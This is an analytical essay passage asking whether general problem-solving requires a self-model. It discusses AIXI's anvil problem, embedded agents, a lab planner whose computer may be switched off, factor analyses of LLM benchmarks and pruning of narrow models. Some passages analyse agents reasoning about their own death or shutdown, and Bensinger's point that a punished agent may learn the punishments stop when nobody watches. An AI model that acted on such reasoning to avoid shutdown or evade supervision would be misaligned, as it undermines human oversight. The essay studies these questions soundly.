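Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that such a machine might drop an anvil on itself. Its hypotheses are all about what the world will send it next, and its equation assumes that it will choose every later action by the same calculation, from an intact memory. According to Bensinger, it therefore cannot represent the possibility that the anvil will stop or corrupt that calculation. He argues that punishing the machine slightly whenever it lifted the anvil would only teach it to avoid what the programmers recognise as dangerous, and that it might notice that the punishments stop when nobody is there to administer them.

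Part of this argument is too strong. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. They interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its probability of death. For example, if the only two possible observations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the probability of death is 0.1. They prove that an agent of this kind acts exactly as if death were a state in which it receives zero reward forever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are positive, and seek death if they are all negative, although it contains no explicit representation of death.

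AIXI's estimate of its risk of death can be badly wrong, because it falls towards zero the longer AIXI survives, whatever the true risk. Suppose a machine starts with two equally likely hypotheses: its owner will never switch it off permanently, or there is a 10% chance each night that its owner will. Its estimated risk on the first night is 5%. After 20 nights the estimate is only about 1%, because a machine at risk has just a 12% chance of lasting that long. If the risk is real, it is still 10% a night, and about 88 out of a hundred such machines would have been switched off by then. AIXI can still assign a high probability of death to actions it has not taken, so it might leave the anvil alone even after surviving a long time without incident.

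Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who has worked with Hutter, commented on Bensinger's post that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can see its own hand holding a pen, and Hutter thinks it would gradually model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices. Another commenter said that their children would have made similar mistakes long ago without supervision. So the anvil problem doesn't prove that a general reasoner without a built-in self-model must destroy itself. It might learn enough about its body in time, as supervised children do.

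### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Agents like her have no clearly defined input and output channels. They are smaller than their environment, are made of the same sort of parts as it, and can reason about and improve themselves. Demski and Garrabrant write that such an agent must appear in its own model of the world because it cannot fully separate the world from itself. Their paper is an informal survey of obstacles and does not prove this claim.

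Emmy's self-model cannot be complete, since no system can simulate all of itself. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." An embedded agent has to leave a great deal out of its model of the world. In principle it could leave itself out, but whether its predictions would still be good enough depends on what it has to predict.

They also describe a case in which self-knowledge does harm. A program designed to get as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has its own source code and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more money, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now suppose it proves that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. It then takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the statement about the $10 is true, since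 in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. A result called Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, even though the reasoning looks circular, so the program always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

AIXI cannot have this problem, because its present choice is not one of the facts it reasons about. Designers of an embedded system might have reason to leave some facts about its choices out of its model to avoid the same problem.

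### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, put the agent back into its world by changing what it predicts. AIXI weighs programs that describe only its environment. Their agent weighs whole *universes*, each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. Given its history *h*, the agent's prediction has two factors:

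P(action *a*, then observation *e* | *h*) = P(*a* | *h*) × P(*e* | *h*, *a*)

Meulemans and colleagues call P(*a* | *h*) the self-model and P(*e* | *h*, *a*) the environment model. Both come from the same set of universes, so the agent's own behaviour is evidence about everything else, including other agents that resemble it.

Suppose a machine plays a prisoner's dilemma against another of the same make. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other machine's choice as fixed should defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the other does. An agent that is 90% sure that both will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates.

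This is an advantage only if one accepts that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about a choice it cannot influence. Meulemans and colleagues defend that position, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. Supporters of causal decision theory would say the agent needlessly gave up points.

Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an agent has to model itself to predict others who are trying to predict it. But an older design, reflective AIXI, can already handle this, since its hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents of its own kind. Meulemans and colleagues grant that such agents can learn to predict each other accurately while each treats itself as separate from its environment. An agent's model of another agent may include a description of itself, but only as part of what the other agent expects. Another design, Self-AIXI, predicts its own actions with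 a separate model, so it has a self-model without treating itself as part of the world.

An agent that models itself as part of the world also faces a new risk. It may take any departure from its routine as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, and so never depart from the routine and never test this belief. The ideal agents are as uncomputable as AIXI, and they must all share one *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. Meulemans and colleagues have shown that an agent can consistently model itself as part of the world and what it may gain by doing so, but not that every capable agent must model itself this way.

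The failures of simpler designs don't settle whether a solver must model itself either. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that uses a single predictor for its actions and observations. They noted that people had usually assumed without proof that this version would fail. They proved that the predictor can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it, but only if an adversary chooses the actions. An agent that chose its own actions might never produce a sequence that causes this failure. They also found that a standard adjustment to the probabilities lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions.

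### What an agent must be able to tell apart

Bennett (2026) proves in *No Selves, No Consciousness* that the most basic grade of self-model is necessary. The proof is part of an account of what would count as evidence of consciousness, but one can also apply it to reasoning.

Theorem 2 concerns a system that updates an internal state after each episode and chooses its actions based on that state. Suppose the system can do better by responding differently to episodes it caused than to episodes it only observed, even when their content is otherwise the same. Then its state must encode which kind of episode occurred, because if both kinds left it in the same state, it would act the same way after both and lose the benefit.

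A robot might have to decide whether to cover some equipment in case it rains. When the needle of a barometer falls by itself, rain follows 90% of the time, but when the robot knocks the needle down, rain follows 20% of the time. If the two cases are equally common and the robot stores only that the needle is low, its best option is to always cover the equipment, which is the right decision 55% of the time. If it also stores whether it knocked the needle down, it can be right 85% of the time.

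In chess, this distinction doesn't help a player find the best move. The best move depends on the position, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved, but not on who chose those moves. If Stockfish took over a game from a beginner, its best move would be the same as if it had made the beginner's moves itself. Knowing who played which moves might help it guess an opponent's weaknesses, but it doesn't need that to play perfectly. The theorem's condition therefore fails, which explains why a chess engine can do without even this level of self-model.

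The condition can also fail outside closed games, if the robot's log already contains the entry "needle knocked by arm 3", as with the technicians' record of the overheated sample. The theorem requires a difference in the robot's state, but leaves open whether that difference has to involve any idea of a self. A solver has to keep its actions apart from its observations because it acts and learns from the results, whether or not it is part of the world. AIXI has to do this too, although it acts from outside.

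### Is a reply from a listener enough for a self?

Bennett's Theorem 4 is about a more elaborate self. A speaker has to tell a listener whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. Half of all listeners take the signal literally and the other half reverse it, and the speaker doesn't know which kind it has. It may first send one test signal and see how the listener reads it. A speaker that ignores the response succeeds at most half the time, but one that uses it can succeed every time by sending the true bit if the listener took the test signal literally and the opposite bit if not.

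Bennett says that using the response requires a *second-order self*, which is the speaker's model of how the listener models the speaker. But in the proof, the speaker only needs to know whether this listener reverses signals and to follow a rule with two cases. The listeners in the game have no model of the speaker, so the speaker can't be modelling one. The same method works on a light switch that an electrician may have wired upside down. Flicking it once to see what happens raises your chance of getting the light you want from one half to certainty, even though the switch has no model of you.

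Bennett's simulations support the same modest conclusion. With more symbols and more possible codes, a speaker that sent two well-chosen test signals got its message across 93% of the time, compared with 19% for a speaker that assumed the listener still used the code from training. This is good evidence that testing the channel helps. A model of how one appears to others would matter in a richer game, such as one where listeners discounted messages from speakers they thought boastful.

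Theorem 5 raises the same difficulty. In it, a player can pay to give up the option of cheating, which makes it rational for the other player to trust them. Bennett holds that this move requires a *third-order self*, but a time lock on a safe also removes options in advance. Theorem 6 is that a certain kind of learner can arrive at a particular fact about the self if every correct policy for a task implies that fact. People disagree about which tasks meet this condition.

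### A planner that somebody may switch off

Suppose a laboratory planner has to run a ten-hour chemical reaction, and the heater must be turned down at the sixth hour. The planner can wait and send the order then, which works 95% of the time if its computer is running. Or it can set a timer at the start, which is less precise and works 85% of the time. The planner runs on machine B12, a computer in the basement, and technicians have posted a notice that there is a 30% chance they will switch off B12 at the fifth hour.

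If the planner's model has no variable for that computer, the notice doesn't change its predictions about the heater. With the variable, the chance that the later order works is 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%.

| Plan | Predicted success without a variable for B12 | Predicted success with one |
|---|---|---|
| Send the order at the sixth hour | 95% | 66.5% |
| Set the timer at the start | 85% | 85% |

The planner without the variable wrongly chooses to wait. It gets the chemistry and the timer right, and errs only about events that depend on what it will do later, such as the sixth-hour order and any measurements it was going to take afterwards.

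Without representing any computer, a planner could learn from experience that orders late in a long plan fail 30% of the time. That would be enough if the risk never changed. But the planner also has to respond when the technicians cancel the work or install a battery that keeps B12 running. To get those cases right, its model must connect the notice and the battery with its later orders.

The planner can do all of this without representing B12 as itself. It needs the information that B12 may turn off and that B12 sends the heater its sixth-hour order. Both are facts about a machine, and a second planner in another building could use them to make the same prediction. The warning about surviving machines applies here too. After many nights without a shutdown, the planner's own record would make B12 look safer than it is, and the technicians' records for similar computers would correct that.

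In the comments on Bensinger's post, a reader imagined AIXI discovering a computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always matched its own. AIXI could test the connection by changing BRAIN slightly at a harmless moment. Bensinger agreed, but replied that AIXI would treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel, and that people are more careful with things they think are themselves. The reader answered that AIXI would still expect destroying BRAIN to stop its own outputs from affecting anything, which seems reason enough to be careful.

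The reader is right about the planner's problem, but an on-off variable will not cover every case. Suppose the technicians restore B12 from last week's backup. The machine is running, but it no longer has yesterday's results, so it may not continue yesterday's plan. Predicting this requires some information about how B12 chooses its orders, namely that they depend on its memory. Bensinger's worry has more force here, because AIXI's equation assumes an intact memory. But this dependence is also a third-person fact, and a differently designed system could use it.

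Third-person facts are not enough when the planner cannot tell which machine they apply to. Suppose the basement holds two identical computers, B12 and B13, and the notice concerns only B12. A complete description of both would not help the planner choose between waiting and setting the timer. It has to find out which computer sends its orders, perhaps by sending a harmless one and seeing which computer's light blinks. Bensinger similarly says that AIXI can consider every way the world might be but not every way AIXI might be located in the world. The blink functions as self-locating information because it connects the planner's current choices with one particular machine. Engineers could also supply that connection by printing "B12" on every order, and it would then look like any other fact.

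### How much each grade gains from embedding

Under Bennett's Theorem 2, an agent needs the most basic grade of self-model whenever that model brings a benefit that the rest of the record does not. Such cases are more common for an agent that is part of the world, because it often observes its own past actions, but they can also arise for an agent outside the world.

Embedding most clearly supports a modest need for self-location. If people or accidents can interfere with the machine that carries out a plan, good predictions sometimes depend on information about that machine and its connection to the plan. This is an inference from the planner, not a theorem. It doesn't show that a solver needs to know that the machine is an AI, who built it or whether somebody is testing it, unless the task depends on those things.

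There is similar support for the claim that a solver must know what it can do, because the 95% in the planner's calculation is already an estimate of its own reliability. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person travelling to a new city, who plans the route but not each step and trusts themselves to work out the rest. An agent too small to plan everything in advance needs some estimate of how well it will cope later, though again this could be a statistic about a type of machine.

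The claim that a solver must know how it works has the least support. The planner needs to allow for a restored backup, but it doesn't need to know how its own reasoning leads from a notice to a plan. An exact model of that reasoning would not fit inside the planner, and the program that always takes the $5 shows that even a correct proof about one's own choices can lead to a bad choice.

The DeepMind theorem about world models comes close to proving the inference about the planner. If B12's power supply were one of the environment's states and enough goals depended on it, a competent agent would have to model when the supply fails. But the theorem assumes that the agent can always keep acting and can return to any earlier state, which is no longer true once somebody has switched the agent off.

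## Is general ability one capacity or many?

The bundle argument assumes that general ability consists of many narrower competences. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether this is true of people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at puzzles about shapes.

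Psychologists measure such links with a *correlation*, which is 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. Spearman proposed that mental tests correlate because they all draw on a single *general factor*, or *g*. Statisticians estimate *g* with the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation. Estimates of *g* also don't depend much on the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that if many people take two different sets of varied tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly.

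These findings do not settle whether *g* is a cause or a summary. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017). Several thermometers give similar readings because the temperature causes them all. An economic index summarizes many numbers, but it doesn't cause any company to succeed. People have a single general capacity if *g* is like the temperature, but they could have a bundle of capacities if it is like the index.

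### How a bundle can produce a general factor

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if there is no general ability. Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 tiny abilities, and that being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another. Each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about 250 of the 500 abilities that each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5.

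Tests can also draw on different shares of the pool. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the fractions of the pool that the two tests use:

correlation = √(*p*₁ × *p*₂)

A test that uses 90% of the pool and one that uses 40% should correlate at √0.36, or 0.6.

Suppose people take ten tests, each using half the pool. Every pair of tests would correlate at about 0.5, and the general factor would account for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation, well within the human range. Total scores on two separate sets of ten such tests would correlate at about 0.91. So Thomson's model also reproduces the agreement between different sets of tests, although only about one of the thousand abilities would be used in all ten tests of a set.

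Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to simulate boys' scores on ten tests. Each of the 145 dice represented a small ability, and a boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Thomson and some students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The scores passed Spearman's statistical test for a general factor, even though Thomson had made sure that there wasn't one. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys even to begin to distinguish these correlations from those that a real general factor would produce.

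Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the mathematics left the question open. *Measuring mental capacity* compared modern versions of the two theories, which imply very different things about how the brain works, and found them statistically indistinguishable, so the question is still open in that respect.

Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, objects that any of Thomson's tiny abilities can help with any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has replaced one *g* with many small ones. This is a fair point against anyone who uses Thomson to support the bundle view as Hanson or Minsky would state it. Their bundles contain competences that are each useful for something in particular, such as reading a map, whereas Thomson's pool contains ingredients that many competences share. His model shows that a general factor doesn't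 require a single capacity, but it doesn't show that the competences themselves are separate.

Van der Maas and colleagues favour another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another grow. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In their model, genes and surroundings set a separate limit for each ability, and these limits are unrelated. Suppose there are two abilities, and each ends up at its own limit plus a fifth of the other's final level. Ann's limits are 10 for vocabulary and 5 for reasoning, while Ben's are 5 for both. Ben's reasoning ends up at about 6.3 and Ann's at about 7.3, because her larger vocabulary raised her reasoning more. Across a population, the two abilities would correlate at about 0.38 if their limits varied equally.

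If many abilities all help each other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor. Critics object that the general factor is already stable at age three, when the abilities should have had little time to influence each other. Van der Maas and colleagues reject this objection, but allow that all three explanations of *g* may be partly right.

### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

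Researchers have applied the same methods to AI models, using standard sets of test questions, called *benchmarks*, instead of mental tests. Early results conflicted. One study of 29 language models found three factors, while another of 591 models found a general factor that accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

More recent work has mostly found one large factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard that includes tests of both academic knowledge and paid professional work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used earlier scores from the same source. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied a smaller group of models released up to 2025. The research group Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a weaker general factor in a more varied collection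 of scores.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

Zhu's analysis covers 96 configurations, so the same model can appear more than once with different reasoning settings. The analyses used different methods and benchmarks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but most are higher than the human figure.

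Thomson's model could still account for Zhu's 79%, but only if each of the twelve benchmarks used about 78% of the pool of small abilities. That is a lot of overlap, but it may not be absurd for language models, since all twelve require reading a question and writing an answer.

Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so comparing old and new models makes any two benchmarks look related. In a more detailed analysis with three factors, Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, and the first factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%. The sample is too small to establish the size of the true drop, or even that there is one. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Progress over time therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor.

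The variation left after removing the general factor is harder to interpret. Krakauer found that scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science, and scores on school arithmetic with scores on coding. Scores from different pairs tended to correlate negatively, which Krakauer takes as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But removing a general factor from five benchmarks makes the remaining scores roughly cancel out, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two pairs may be real, but the negative correlations are mostly what removing the factor would produce anyway, and 19 models is a very small sample.

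Zhu has better evidence that one number is not enough. Standard statistical rules supported only a single factor, but Zhu then hid each of the four professional-work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The three-factor summary did better than the average under the prediction methods that worked best, but worse under some others. So the benchmarks probably measure more than one thing, although the extra information is small compared with what they have in common.

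Epoch AI's second factor was also small and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer but worse at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness". Epoch AI took this as slight evidence that models become good at what their developers work on. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not made its models of the time exceptional at advanced mathematics.

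This suggests a cause of the general factor with no close parallel in Thomson's or van der Maas's accounts of people. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives all the scores, with a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are unrelated but customers want, and developers pay for, all of them. Similarly, rich countries may win medals in both swimming and rowing because they pay for both, not because swimming makes anybody better at rowing. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

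### What a factor analysis cannot find

Another limitation of factor analysis, which matters for self-models, is that it can only detect abilities that vary between the models in the sample. The ADeLe Team, which develops alternative ways of testing AI, points out that an ability will not show up as a factor if every model of a generation has it or if every model lacks it.

Nearly all the models in these studies are large language models trained in broadly similar ways. If they all had some grade of self-model and needed it to perform well, the factor analysis would look the same as if none of them had one. The size of the general factor is therefore not evidence for or against the open-world claim.

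The ADeLe Team also thinks it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities while calling them jagged, meaning very good at some things and oddly bad at others. This is less convincing, because a general factor can explain how models differ from one another even when each model's abilities vary widely from task to task. If three models score 10, 20 and 30 on counting letters and 70, 80 and 90 on law, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet each model is far better at law than at counting letters.

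In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) described a single model's profile using 18 scales chosen in advance, for abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. They rated 16,108 questions for how much of each ability they demand, usually from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a scale depends on how demanding the questions can become before the model starts to fail.

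Suppose a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands them at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. Its level 4 in the third ability doesn't make up for that shortfall, which a single overall score would hide.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that knowledge depended mainly on model size, while reasoning and the understanding of other minds improved most in models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This is better evidence for several capacities than a leftover factor is, because it identifies changes that raise some abilities much more than others. It does not show that the abilities are independent, and Zhou and colleagues found moderate correlations between the questions' demands on different scales.

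*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* extended the comparison to 21 models and found steady improvement in all ten groups of abilities it examined. In each group, at least one model had passed level 5, the highest level in the questions, which for academic knowledge corresponds to graduate education or beyond. The comparison left out Claude models and any task that needs tools or images. Still, if a model's weakest ability keeps improving, that ability can eventually exceed what people can do, even if its mix of abilities remains just as uneven.

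The scales deliberately divide general ability into parts, but some of those parts are metacognitive, meaning they concern the solver's own thinking. This makes it harder to defend the bundle argument's second premise, that every competence is possible without a self-model.

### Many local rules or one algorithm

Test scores give only indirect evidence about how any one model works. *Interpretability* researchers instead examine the calculations inside a model. Two studies of how language models do simple arithmetic illustrate the disagreement over whether the models use many local rules or shared algorithms.

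In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they studied did arithmetic with what they called a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and each made the answers that fitted its pattern more likely. No single rule was enough to do a sum, but many together usually singled out the right answer. The researchers found no general procedure like the column addition that children learn at school.

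In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found something much more like an algorithm in the three models they studied. The models represented numbers as points on a kind of spiral and added two numbers by combining their positions on it, much as you can add hours by moving the hand of a clock. The spiral also played a part in subtraction, multiplication and division.

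The two results may partly describe the same mechanism at different scales. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 3 looks like a local rule on its own, but it could be part of a spiral that repeats every ten numbers. If both studies are right, what looks like one ability can consist of many rules, and abilities that look separate can share a representation. We can infer little about open-ended work from either result, since arithmetic is about as fixed as a domain can be.

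### Fodor's objection

If general ability consists of many capacities, something must still coordinate them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this point to object to the idea that the mind consists only of *modules*, specialised mechanisms that each handle one kind of problem.

Some psychologists had proposed that people have a module for detecting cheats in social exchanges. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor replied that such a module is useful only if something has already identified the situation as a social exchange. Whatever does this must also process situations that are not social exchanges, so it has to be less specialised than the module. If it is also a module, something else must select its inputs. Fodor thought this would lead either to a mechanism that isn't specialised or to a sign of social exchange that the senses could detect directly, and he found the second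 possibility hard to believe.

Tredoux raises a similar problem for anyone who takes Thomson's model as a description of how the mind works. If thousands of tiny abilities cooperate on a problem, something has to keep them from all working on the same part, and something has to combine their results.

### A router with three solvers

Imagine a research system that has to predict whether a chemical will survive a year in a warm warehouse. It contains three solvers. One searches published papers, one fits trends to past measurements, and one simulates the molecules. A *router* receives each question and sends it to one of them. Half the questions concern familiar chemicals and half concern new kinds, and the solvers succeed at these rates:

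| Solver | Familiar chemicals | New kinds of chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 80% | 10% |
| Trend fitting | 70% | 30% |
| Simulation | 60% | 55% |

If the router always chooses the simulation, which has the best average, the system is right 57.5% of the time. This rises to 67.5% if the router sends familiar chemicals to the literature search and new ones to the simulation. The router can make these choices by estimating each solver's chance of success on each question.

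Such an estimate is already a small self-model of the whole system, because it is information inside the system about what the system can do. If we consider the router alone, the estimate is only information about three other programs. The same ambiguity arose with McCarthy's reasoning program that supervises a theorem prover. But someone who claims that the bundle as a whole has general ability has to count the router and the information it uses as part of the bundle. The self-model need not include that the system is an AI, who built it, or where it is.

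A defender of the bundle view can reply that the router doesn't need estimates, because it could learn a two-entry table by trial and error. The table would send familiar chemicals to the literature search and new ones to the simulation. With this table, the system also answers 67.5% of the questions correctly. Someone who read the table could infer at most which solver is best for each kind of chemical, not how good any solver is or whether the system is likely to be right. The reply succeeds in a fixed domain, and it would work equally well for a program choosing between several methods of playing chess.

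The reply is weaker when conditions change. Suppose somebody adds a large archive of papers on new chemicals, and the literature search now succeeds on 70% of questions about them. The table will keep sending those questions to the simulation until enough trials have corrected it. A router that represents what each solver depends on could switch to the literature search as soon as it received information about the archive.

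The table also needs an entry for every kind of question, and nobody has listed the kinds that come up in open-ended work. A router could handle an unfamiliar question by comparing what it demands with what each solver can do. Zhou and colleagues make this comparison using their profiles, and they suggest using their method to decide which AI model should handle a task. They tested their predictor on kinds of task it had not seen before. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 85% of the time. For the least predictable of the 15 models, the figure was 73%.

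That predictor is a separate program, so engineers could keep all such information outside the models themselves. But if the predictor also does the routing, it coordinates a larger system that contains a model of its own abilities. The larger system would lack this self-model only if people did the routing, as phone owners do when they choose which app to open.

The theorem about world models strengthens this point. If the router is the agent and the three solvers are its environment, then sending a question about a new chemical to the simulation is an action with a 55% probability of success. Under the theorem's conditions, a router that did well on enough multi-step goals, such as getting at least 15 right answers from 25 uses of the simulation, would have to contain a good estimate of that probability. As with the red and blue buttons, a large enough lookup table could do equally well,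 but it would also contain the estimate. The theorem doesn't cover the new archive, because the archive changes a success rate.

A system can sometimes avoid routing by trying every solver. If the three solvers fail independently, at least one of them will be right about a new kind of chemical 72% of the time, which is better than any of them can do alone. This is an answer to Fodor that doesn't require estimating the solvers' abilities, but it does require a quick way to recognise the right answer. A proof checker provides one in mathematics, but the only sure way to check a prediction about what a year in a warehouse will do to a chemical is to wait a year. Without a quick check, the system has to choose between the solvers' answers, and for that it needs to know how reliable each solver is.

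## Can the strongest narrow ability be built without breadth?

Chess and Go are easy to separate from the rest of the world, so it isn't surprising that narrow programs have mastered them. In harder domains, the strongest systems might all be broad. That wouldn't make the strong claim true, but an engineer who wanted a very capable system without a self-model might not be able to get one by building a narrow system.

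Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, write that the most competent AI systems in any domain are now general ones. Chess is an exception, but the best systems for mathematics and programming also contain a lot of information about unrelated subjects such as Roman history and home cooking. This may be only because it is convenient for a company to sell one general model for many purposes. Or a network may sometimes have to learn broadly to become very good at something narrow.

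### A skill that networks learn only with its ingredients

Michaud and colleagues tested the second possibility with an artificial task about *parity*, which is whether a group of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has 64 digits, of which four separate groups of four matter, and the network isn't told which digits belong to which group. Four extra digits act as switches, one for each group. In the simple subtasks, only one switch is on, and the right answer is the parity of its group. In the composite subtask, all four switches are on, and the right answer is the parity of all 16 digits in the four groups.

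A network that can do the simple subtasks can combine their answers to do the composite one. If the four groups are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd because three of them are odd. A network without the simple subtasks has to find all 16 digits at once. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 digits does no better than a coin toss, because the missing digit can always reverse the answer.

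The team trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of all five subtasks, and 27 of them learned the composite subtask within two billion samples, typically needing no more than 200 million. The team trained another 40 networks on only the composite subtask. None learned it within two billion samples, although they trained on far more examples of it than the successful networks typically needed.

These networks had two hidden layers, the layers of artificial neurons between input and output. The first may compute the four small parities and the second may combine them. But 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite subtask from the mixture, though much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues infer that training on the mixture also helps in some way besides letting later layers build on earlier ones.

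The simple subtasks that helped here are ingredients of the composite one, as times tables are of long division. The experiment gives no evidence that unrelated tasks would help too. The result is also limited to what networks learn through ordinary training, since a programmer who knew which 16 digits mattered could write a one-line program that always solved the composite task but could do none of the simple ones.

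Michaud and colleagues stress that their task is fairly contrived and that they don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They also point out that in many domains, engineers can train good specialists on data from that domain alone. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment therefore shows that breadth is sometimes needed in practice to learn a narrow skill, but not how often. It also complicates the picture of general ability as a pile of separate tools, because a learner may need several tools before it can pick up another.

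### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

Even if a skill requires broad training, engineers could train a broad network and then remove the parts they didn't want. This is called *pruning*, and engineers usually retrain the network briefly afterward to recover lost performance. They could also use *distillation*, which means training a small new network to imitate the outputs of a large one.

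Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, to make a specialist that predicts text in Python code files. For a given specialist size and amount of training data, pruning Llama did substantially better than distillation or training a new network from scratch. Pruning also did better in a simpler test, recognising handwritten even digits.

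The comparison of language models favours pruning in one respect, because it doesn't count the data from Llama's original training, which had already benefited the pruned model. The result supports pruning for somebody who already has a general model, which is how Michaud and colleagues present it, but it doesn't show that a model specialised in Python needs broad training.

They also tried removing the parts of Llama that they estimated contributed least to predicting Python. After moderate retraining, the result was about as good as when they removed parts at random. If Python and cookery relied on separate sets of neurons, one would expect the targeted pruning to do better. Michaud and colleagues conclude that, as far as their method can detect, the relevant skills are spread through the network. Another possible explanation is that the retraining was enough to repair the damage in both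 cases.

They had more control over the parity networks. They trained some on two unrelated families of subtasks, then pruned as much as they could while preserving one family. A little retraining could often bring back part of the other family, although this varied a lot between networks. They then trained the network further on the wanted family, with a penalty that pushed it to rely on fewer neurons. In the networks trained this way, the wanted skill survived heavier pruning and they could no longer recover the unwanted one.

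Michaud and colleagues did not test what their pruned language models could still do outside Python. This matters for self-models because Llama's training text presumably included a lot about AI systems, and a Python specialist made by pruning Llama might retain some of that knowledge. High scores on Python files would not show whether it did.

### Many circuits or one algorithm

The paper ends with two explanations of why general models are general. They may have learned many different *circuits*, mechanisms that each serve a particular task, which is close to the bundle view. Or their intelligence may come from a single algorithm that they apply to everything, which is closer to Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson.

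The explanations lead to different predictions about specialists. If Llama's Python ability consists of Python circuits, engineers should in principle be able to move those circuits into a much smaller network, leaving out medicine, history and cookery, without making it any worse at Python. But if the ability is mostly a general algorithm applied to Python, a network too small to hold the algorithm would program poorly. A network that did hold it could quickly learn other subjects, so it would not stay narrow for long. Michaud and colleagues say only that, in this case, building narrow systems as strong as general ones could be challenging.

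These predictions could also apply to self-models. Engineers could remove a model's information about itself, along with its knowledge of cooking, if that information sits in separate circuits. But if the model uses the same algorithm to work out what a program will do, what a user wants and what the model itself will do, there may be no separate part to remove.

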